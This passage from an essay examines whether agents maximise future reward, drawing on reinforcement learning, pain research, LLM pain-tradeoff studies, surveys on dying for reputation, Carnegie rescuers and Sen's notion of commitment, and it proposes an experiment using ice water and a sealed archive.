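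Another condition implies that a gamble between two options can't be better than both of them. Engineers often break it when they limit an agent's average pain rather than its pain on each occasion. If the average must be no worse than −6, the recruit does best by taking the full ordeal with probability 3/4 and otherwise staying out, which gives her an average approval of 7.5. She prefers this gamble to staying out for certain, and the limit forbids choosing the full ordeal with certainty.

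The last condition is, roughly, that if the same event comes before two possible futures, it may change how much the agent prefers one to the other, but not which one it prefers. A recruit who allows herself 6 units of pain a day breaks this condition, because she would choose the middle at the start of the day but refuse it after a pain of −4. She can meet the condition by keeping a running total of the day's pain and treating it as part of her situation.

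Whether a single reward is enough depends on the kind of limit the designer wants. A very large penalty is probably adequate for most purposes, since even a cautious person accepts a tiny risk of severe pain whenever she crosses a road. The harder practical problem is choosing the size of the penalty in advance.

Wang and Uchibe point out that safe reinforcement learning tries to prevent failures by building in constraints, whereas learners such as MaxPain have to learn from failing. A MaxPain learner could go through an ordeal of −8 before learning to avoid it.

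### Weights that follow bodily need

A limit on pain can stay the same from day to day. In the homeostatic theory of Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin, by contrast, the value of an outcome depends on the state of the body. Their *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014) defines an agent's drive as its distance from an ideal internal state, such as the right temperature and enough water. Reward is the reduction in drive:

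reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose drive is the square of the distance from the ideal temperature, and a swim cools the body by 1 degree. A swimmer at the ideal temperature goes from a drive of 0 to 1, so the cold gives her a reward of −1. If she is already 2 degrees too cold, her drive rises from 4 to 9 and the reward is −5. If she has come out of a sauna 2 degrees too hot, her drive falls from 4 to 1 and the reward is +3.

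The reward here does not have a fixed size, and even its sign changes. But the agent still maximises it, and Keramati and Gutkin show that, when agents discount future rewards, doing so amounts to keeping the body as close as possible to its ideal state.

The theory is about bodily needs, and it is unclear whether approval works the same way. It would if praise meant more to a lonely person than to someone who had received compliments all day. A need for approval that can be satisfied could also explain why the recruit chooses the middle option. Suppose the first 4 units of approval count for 1.5 each and each further unit for only 0.3. The middle option is then worth 6 − 5 = 1, and the full ordeal is worth 6 + 1.8 − 8 = −0.2. But people don't have an obvious ideal level of approval, and those who already have the most don't always stop seeking it.

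### Withdrawal that overrides learned value

Pain sometimes controls behaviour without being weighed against anything else. Seymour notes that innate responses to pain begin within a few hundred milliseconds and are strong enough to override whatever else an animal is doing. Through Pavlovian learning, an animal can also come to produce these responses early, when it notices a sign that pain is coming. The woman on the jetty may decide to jump and still step back involuntarily when the spray hits her.

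In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Seymour and colleagues built this tendency into an artificial learner. One system learns the value of each action from rewards and punishments together, as in the single-reward design. A separate fear system learns only how much pain to expect in each situation, and pushes the agent to withdraw. A weight, ω, controls how much influence the fear system has.

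For the woman on the jetty, the learned value of jumping is 1.2 and the expected pain is 6. If the first system has a weight of 1 − ω and fear pushes her back with a strength of 6ω, she jumps only if 1.2 × (1 − ω) is greater than 6ω, which means ω must be below 1/6. Pain counts twice, once in the total of 1.2 and again in the push to withdraw. An observer who assumed she decided by the simple sum would conclude that she minded the cold more, or cared about her friends' approval less, than she did.

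Mahajan and colleagues ran the learner through grid worlds with painful squares. With ω fixed at 0.5, it received less pain than without the fear system but needed more steps to reach the goal. With ω at 0.9, it did badly on both measures because it avoided pain so strongly that it had trouble finding the goal. In another maze, a learner without fear chose about equally often between a small reward and a larger one behind a painful patch, while a fearful learner preferred the small reward.

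The learner that performed best adjusted ω according to its uncertainty, which it measured by a running average of the size of its recent prediction errors. It was cautious at first and took more risks as its surroundings became predictable. It was almost as safe as the learner with ω fixed at 0.5, and much more efficient.

To see whether people do something similar, the team had 28 volunteers face jellyfish in virtual reality. On each of 240 trials, a volunteer touched the jellyfish or withdrew, and the wrong choice made a real electric shock more likely. For two of the four kinds of jellyfish, though, a shock followed half the time in the first half of the experiment, whatever the volunteer did. In the second half, the right choice avoided the shock 80 per cent of the time.

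Direct measures of choices and reaction times showed no significant bias towards withdrawal, which Mahajan and colleagues attribute to noise. But when they fitted models to the same data, one with a flexible fear weight did better than one with a fixed weight. This is only modest support for a flexible weight, because uncertainty fell during the experiment and never rose again, so fear may have weakened just because the volunteers got used to the shocks. The team says a stricter test would also include jellyfish that become less predictable.

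They also accept that a single system that was more sensitive to punishment might behave similarly in the simulations. The two explanations predict different behaviour when withdrawing causes the pain. If a jellyfish shocks only people who back away, someone who simply minds shocks more should be keener to touch it, while someone with a strong reflex will tend to back away and get the shock.

A drawback of a flexible fear system outside the laboratory is that avoidance can keep fear from fading. If the woman never jumps, she never finds out how predictable the water is. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in chronic pain, when patients avoid moving and so don't discover that they could move safely.

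### Language models and described pain

Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, asked nine language models to play a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The instructions told them to maximise points, but also said that choosing 3 would bring a momentary pain, rated from 1 to 10. The game didn't involve social approval. Over 50 runs at each level, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly chose 3 when the pain was mild and switched once it passed a threshold, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain however mild it was. The models received only a description of pain, so they may have been repeating patterns from human writing, and Keeling and colleagues say the experiment doesn't test whether models feel anything. These models are now out of date. Valen Tagliabue and Leonard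 Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, later found that some newer models' stated preferences matched their behaviour in a virtual environment fairly well, but that their answers to a well-being questionnaire changed when the researchers altered the prompts without changing the meaning.

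## Sacrifices made for approval that will never be received

People accept suffering, and sometimes death, for a good opinion that nobody will be able to express to them. In all the cases so far, by contrast, the agent is still there to receive its reward: the blood donor hears the applause, the recruit joins the fraternity and the robot reaches its goal. The simple sum assumes that choices aim at future reward of this kind.

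### Death now or a bad name later

Vonasch and colleagues, whose student participants touched worms and ice to protect their reputations, also asked Americans recruited online to choose between two futures. In one, they would die immediately and their community would remember them fondly. In the other, they would live into their nineties and everyone would hold them in high esteem until they died, but false rumours would then spread that they had sexually abused children. Newspapers would report the rumours, and nobody would ever disprove them.

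About 30 per cent of the 112 respondents chose to die at once, with a margin of error from 22 to 39 per cent. Women chose death more often than men (34 per cent against 22), but the difference could easily be due to chance in a sample this small.

An agent that counts only the reward it will receive should never choose to die now in order to be remembered fondly. Suppose a woman of 35 expects 55 more years, each with a net reward of 10. If she lives, she receives 550. If she dies now, she receives nothing, because only other people will have the fond memories. The rumours don't reduce the 550, since they start when she is no longer there to hear them. Giving less weight to distant years makes the 550 smaller but can't make it negative.

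The same sample also considered a version in which the community would believe the false story while they were still alive, and 53 per cent chose death. A reward maximiser might well do the same, because decades among people who hate you could be worse than nothing. If the disgrace comes only after death, respondents never receive any of the disapproval, so the share choosing death should have fallen to zero if they were maximising reward, but it fell by less than half.

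Careless answers are unlikely to explain this. About 60 per cent of the respondents would have had to pick at random to produce 30 per cent by accident, but only three of the original 115 failed the researchers' attention check.

The bigger problem is that the choice was hypothetical, like the earlier ones about jail and amputation. Vonasch and colleagues accept that people don't always predict their own behaviour well. A respondent who says she would rather die than have people think she abused children is also expressing how much she detests child abuse. The simple sum can explain her answer quite well, because neither future will happen and the only reward at stake is the small satisfaction of giving the more honourable answer.

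The 30 per cent figure is therefore almost useless as an estimate of how many people would really die for a posthumous reputation. It is better evidence that many people care at least a little about what others will believe after they are dead, since someone who didn't care would have nothing to express.

Vonasch and colleagues also point to real people who risked or chose death over dishonour, such as duellists and Japanese samurai. These examples mostly resemble the version that produced the 53 per cent figure, because a duellist who refused to fight would have to live with the disgrace, while one who fought could hope to survive and enjoy his restored honour.

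### People who risk their lives

The Carnegie medal goes to civilians in the United States and Canada who risk their lives to an extraordinary degree to save someone else. In one announcement, the Carnegie Hero Fund Commission (2014) named 22 recipients, four of whom had died in the attempt.

Rescuers who survive can receive plenty of approval, so a rescue doesn't by itself refute the assumption of future reward. But if a rescuer has a 4 in 22 chance of dying and values the rest of her life at 550, the approval she gets for surviving must be worth at least 4/18 × 550, or about 122, to make up for the risk. That equals about twelve good years, which seems more than a medal and some applause are worth. The approval needed may be smaller, because the Commission honours only extreme risks, rescuers may underestimate the danger, and someone who stands by while a stranger drowns may face years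 of guilt and blame.

Rescuers don't describe making any such calculation. For *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought*, Rand and Epstein (2014) collected 51 statements from published interviews in which medal recipients explained how they had decided to act. Online participants rated the statements from 1 (intuitive and fast) to 7 (reasoned and slow). The average was 2.61, and 47 of the 51 fell below the midpoint. For comparison, the raters gave an average of 2.84 to other people's descriptions of following their intuition and 6.23 to descriptions of careful reasoning. Christine Marty, a student who rescued a 69-year-old from a car in a flash flood, said: "I'm thankful I was able to act and not think about it."

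To test whether rescuers simply had no time to think, Rand and Epstein asked another group to estimate how long each rescuer had before it would have been too late. The estimate was at least a minute in 36 of the 51 cases, and rescuers with more time did not describe significantly more deliberation.

Still, heroes' accounts of their own motives are unreliable. Rand and Epstein warn that rescuers may misremember what they thought, and that newspapers may have chosen which interviews to print. Rescuers also have an incentive to leave out any calculation. Hafenbrädl's experiments on good deeds suggest that a rescuer who told a reporter she had weighed the danger against the likely praise would lose much of that praise. And bystanders who thought carefully and decided not to help didn't get medals, so the sample would lean towards fast deciders even if most people in that position deliberate.

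The statements therefore don't rule out that approval played a part, but they do count against the idea that rescuers add up future rewards when deciding to act.

### Imagined approval

One way to keep the assumption of future reward is to find a reward that the agent does receive. Byrnes, who traces the wish to be liked to an inborn brain circuit, proposes one he calls Approval Reward.

On his account, the circuit fires when a person attends to someone who seems to have feelings about them. The reward is positive if a friend or someone they admire seems pleased with them, and negative if that person seems displeased. It is larger when they like the other person more and when the encounter is more arousing.

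Imagining an impressed friend can also set off the circuit, bringing a fainter version of the reward people get when the friend is there. Imagining is quick and always available, so people get into the habit of it. Byrnes guesses that some do it 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. For example, he eventually realized that when he reread one of his blog posts after someone important to him had complimented it, he was picturing that person enjoying each paragraph.

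Byrnes expects imagined approval to keep some influence, at least in the short term, even when a person knows that nobody will ever find out. He compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. Knowing that the spider can't get out doesn't immediately stop the anxiety.

He admits that parts of this are speculative. As far as he knows, nobody has yet identified the groups of neurons that he thinks mark other people as friends or enemies.

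Imagined approval can easily explain small sacrifices. Suppose a woman wades into a lake at night, with nobody around, to free a stranger's dog, and the cold counts for −6. If she later thinks 20 times about how impressed her friends would be, and each thought is worth 0.5, her net gain is 4.

The respondents who chose death are harder to explain, because someone who dies at once has only a moment to enjoy the thought of fond memories. Perhaps they wanted to avoid dread, since if they lived they might spend decades knowing what was coming. But to make a life worth 550 worthless, dread would have to subtract 10 a year for 55 years, canceling out everything good in the person's life, including the high esteem of everyone they know. Most people enjoy their lives even though they already know they will die.

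An agent might also choose to die because the thought of a well-attended funeral feels so good at the moment of choosing. But an agent that maximised reward would enjoy the thought and then choose to live, because she can enjoy it whatever she decides.

If the daydream does make her choose death, the reward has made her favour the plan she was thinking about when it arrived. This is a different theory of what reward does from one in which she aims at future reward.

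### Values shaped by past reward

The AI researcher Alex Turner defends this theory in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that a reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, and that a learner doesn't automatically come to want reward.

Turner's example is going for pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward, and the brain assigns credit to earlier thoughts, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it will be fun to see everyone". Those thoughts become more likely to guide behaviour in similar situations. None of them is about reward, so the person comes to pursue pizza and company. Someone who was thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" might come to pursue reward itself, but Turner sees this as only one of many possible outcomes.

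A process that selects for something doesn't necessarily create agents that want it. Turner gives the example of evolution, which selected for the spread of genes without producing animals that aim to spread them.

A good name could work the same way. Suppose a girl's parents praise her honesty and her friends drop her when she cheats. She grows up avoiding anything that would make people think badly of her. At 35, she recoils from the thought of a future in which she is gone and her whole town believes she abused children. Her reaction doesn't depend on receiving the town's disapproval, because she isn't forecasting any reward.

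Rand and Epstein explain the rescuers' behaviour in much the same way. Helping others usually benefits the helper in everyday life, because friends and colleagues return the favour, so it becomes an automatic response. People then apply it in unusual situations where it might kill them. Rescuers are unlikely to have learned the response from earlier rescues on this scale, because only five people had received two of the 9,697 awards the Commission had made by 2014.

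This theory can also explain why people don't learn to stop caring about their posthumous reputation. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, someone who protects her name and gets no approval for it will value her name a little less next time. But she can't learn from a lack of approval after her death, because she never experiences it.

However, past reward explains why she cares about her reputation better than it explains how much she cares, because her life has also given her many reasons to avoid dying. Rand and Epstein's theory also allows reflection to override an automatic response that doesn't suit the situation. Yet 30 per cent of respondents still chose to die, even though the survey told them plainly that the rumours would start only after their death.

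It is also unclear how far Turner's argument applies to people. In a note added in 2023, he says the essay is about model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a learner's tendency to act without giving it a model of the world to plan with, whereas people do plan. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response, reports that the writer Gwern disagrees with Turner and thinks a broad range of learning algorithms aim at reward. The Q-learner described earlier is arguably one of them, since it picks whichever action has the highest predicted reward.

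Turner thinks that people are weakly motivated by pleasure. He expects that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry. This choice is close to the test he uses to identify an agent that pursues reward. So even if he is right about learning in general, people may partly pursue the good feeling that approval brings.

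### Preferences about a world without oneself

A simpler explanation is that people have preferences about what happens after they die, and act on them. This requires distinguishing reward, which the agent receives, from utility, a number that represents how much the agent prefers one outcome to another. An agent can have preferences about outcomes it will never observe.

Suppose the woman of 35 assigns a utility of 10 to each further year of life and −600 to a future in which her town believes she abused children, whether or not she is alive to see it. Living 55 more years is then worth 550 − 600 = −50, and dying is worth 0. She still maximises her utility by choosing death, but her choice depends mostly on an event that can't reward or punish her.

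An analyst could write the −600 down as a reward if her preferences meet the last section's conditions for a single reward. But "reward" would then only describe her preferences, and no signal would ever reach her. The assumption of future reward would be true by definition and wouldn't predict anything about death.

In the standard model of reinforcement learning, an agent learns from reward and also pursues it. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx suggests that reward is only evidence about what is valuable, so other evidence can change what an agent wants without any new reward. For example, a person wants a donut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less before taking a bite. De Font Reaulx also imagines a man called Kurt who pursues holiness, and argues that the pursuit can explain his psychology even if nothing is really holy. Similarly, a woman might pursue a good reputation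 after death even if it would not benefit her.

Wills and life insurance suggest that people do have preferences of this kind, although they also bring peace of mind while the person is alive. To separate these motives, suppose a dying father must choose how to spend his last hour. He can believe that his children are destitute when they will actually prosper, or believe that they will prosper when they are actually destitute. A father who cared only about his own reward would choose the comforting falsehood. Most parents would probably at least claim that they would choose for their children to prosper.

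Vonasch and colleagues suggest that family may also help explain the survey answers. A person's bad reputation can carry over to their children, so dying to protect the family name might be worthwhile from an evolutionary perspective.

This is less convincing for the choice respondents faced. If a woman of 35 dies now, her children lose their mother while they are young, whereas if she lives into her nineties, they will probably be past 60 when the rumours start. A mother thinking about her children's welfare would therefore have an excellent reason to live. An inherited horror of disgrace could still push her towards death, but then she wouldn't be choosing it for her children's sake. The published results are broken down by sex but not by whether respondents had children, so they can't settle the matter.

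A preference about the world can still come from past rewards. The woman may have learned to assign −600 to a bad reputation through praise in childhood.

### Commitment

In all the explanations so far, the agent chooses what it likes best or what it has learned to favour. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thinks people sometimes do neither. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he criticises a long tradition in economics, which he illustrates with Francis Edgeworth's 1881 claim that self-interest is the only thing that moves an agent. Edgeworth didn't believe this about people in general, but he thought it was close enough to the truth in war and trade.

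Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, explain that Sen's argument relies on distinguishing self-interest from sympathy and commitment. Suppose a stranger falls off a jetty into a freezing lake. A woman who jumps in because her friends will admire her is acting from self-interest. She is acting from sympathy if the stranger's cries distress her and she jumps in to end her own distress as well as his. She is acting from commitment if she jumps in because she thinks she ought to, even though she expects to end up worse off than if she had walked away and felt guilty.

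Relief from distress is a reward, so only commitment clearly conflicts with the simple sum. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a blog post about his work, describes commitment as a choice that leads to an outcome the person doesn't subjectively prefer.

Sen goes further than saying that people have preferences about the world after their death. A woman who maximises utility always chooses the outcome she ranks highest, but Sen doubts that a single ranking can represent a person at all. In a passage quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he complains that economists expect one ranking to reflect a person's interests, represent his welfare, summarise what he thinks should be done and describe what he actually does. He says that anyone who had no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

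According to the abstract of *Rational Fools*, commitment calls for "metarankings", which are rankings of preference rankings. The woman might have one ranking based on her own welfare, with staying dry first, and another based on duty, with rescuing the stranger first. Her metaranking places the duty ranking above the welfare ranking, so she can jump in without pretending that she will enjoy it or that it is good for her.

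Commitment fits some of the rescuers fairly well. Kermit Kubitz, a 60-year-old who fought a man he had just seen stab a girl in a bakery, said he realised that the man could kill him too. He compared the girl to a member of his platoon whom he wouldn't allow anyone to attack. But he also attributed his reaction to instinct. Sen's metarankings seem to involve more reflection than most of the rescuers describe. Reflection and instinct are compatible if a person adopts a principle long before the emergency and then acts on it without thinking.

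Commitment is a worse explanation of the survey. The rumours are false and the respondent has done nothing wrong, so it is hard to see what duty would require her to die to prevent other people's mistake. A better example of commitment would be someone who takes the blame for a friend's crime and never tells anyone. She loses approval for as long as people remember.

### Explanations that fit any choice

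A defender of imagined approval might reply that even the woman who takes the blame may picture someone who knows the truth and admires her for it. This explanation fits whether she chooses death over false rumours or chooses to live, because the defender can infer from either choice how rewarding she found the thought of a good name.

These answers are given after the choice, when someone can assume as much imagined reward as they need to explain it. Since this method can explain any choice, it can't predict which one an agent will make.

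Sen calls a similar manoeuvre "definitional egoism", and notes that the clergyman Joseph Butler argued against it in sermons published in 1726. In the economists' version, choosing one option over another reveals a preference for it, and a person's utility is just a number that represents that preference. An egoist and a "raving altruist" therefore both appear to maximise their own utility, as long as their choices are consistent.

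Sen admits that consistency is at least a testable requirement. A woman who picks death on Monday and life on Tuesday seems to violate it, but a defender can say that her tastes changed overnight, which is hard to disprove.

Byrnes's account has an advantage over definitional egoism because it includes a cause for the reward. The reward is supposed to depend on attention to another person's reaction, on how the agent feels about that person, and on arousal. An experimenter could measure a volunteer's response to imagining her friends' reactions, use it to estimate the size of the reward, and then test whether that estimate predicts what she will endure. The account also predicts that people will sacrifice less for the good opinion of someone they dislike or consider unimportant.

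Byrnes also thinks that sociopaths get very little Approval Reward, so they should rarely give anything up for a posthumous reputation. But this wouldn't show whether other people make such sacrifices because they imagine approval or because approval rewarded them in the past, since someone who never enjoyed praise wouldn't have learned much from it either.

The objection also applies to the other explanations. Any consistent set of choices will fit some utility function, and "commitment" can become a name for whatever self-interest and sympathy fail to explain. These explanations also need predictions that someone writes down before seeing the choice.

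### When discovery is impossible

An experimenter can't kill volunteers or ruin their names, but could offer them real pain for a reputation they will never hear about. Suppose an archive is due to receive a convincing but false report that a volunteer stole from a charity. The archive will stay sealed for 150 years. The volunteer can have the report destroyed by keeping a hand in ice water, and the longer she lasts, the better the chance that a machine will shred it. The machine keeps no record, so nobody will know what she did. (The experimenters would have to invent the archive, as the Florida researchers invented their e-mail.)

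Two other groups would help interpret the result. In one, the archive opens next week. In the other, the machine shreds the report whatever the volunteer does, so any time in the water reflects curiosity or stubbornness.

Suppose volunteers endure pain for 10 seconds when the report is certain to disappear, 25 seconds when the archive holding it opens in 150 years, and 70 seconds when the archive opens next week. Concern for their reputations then adds 60 seconds when they will live to see the consequences and 15 seconds when they won't. An agent that cared only about approval it would receive from other people would endure no more than 10 seconds when the archive opens in 150 years.

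A result like this would refute that version of future reward. All the other explanations allow for the extra 15 seconds, though commitment does so only if the volunteer sees a duty to correct the record. Changes to the experiment could help distinguish the remaining explanations. The predictions in the table are rough, and the first column treats imagined approval as a reward the volunteer is trying to get.

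| Change | Imagined approval | Past reward | Preferences about the world | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hard memory task leaves no attention for picturing future readers | Endures less | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| A new report arrives every day, always in secret | Little change while the thought stays pleasant | Endures less over time | Little change | Little change |
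| A painless pill would make her believe the report is gone | Takes the pill | Refuses it | Refuses it | Refuses it |
| The report is true | Still tries to destroy it | Still tries to destroy it | Still tries to destroy it | Leaves it, if she is committed to honesty |

The daily version allows the effect of past reward to fade. With a learning rate of one tenth and no approval, the learned value of protecting her name would fall to about 35 per cent of its original level after 10 days and 12 per cent after 20. She also learns to avoid the ice because it hurts, so another group should endure it each day for a fixed payment, to show how much of the decline comes from pain alone.

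The memory task is less decisive than it looks, because a distracted volunteer might also forget why she cared about the report. The pill doesn't exist, so an experimenter could only ask people whether they would take it. Their answers would have the same problem as the original survey, because people can easily look principled by refusing an imaginary pill.
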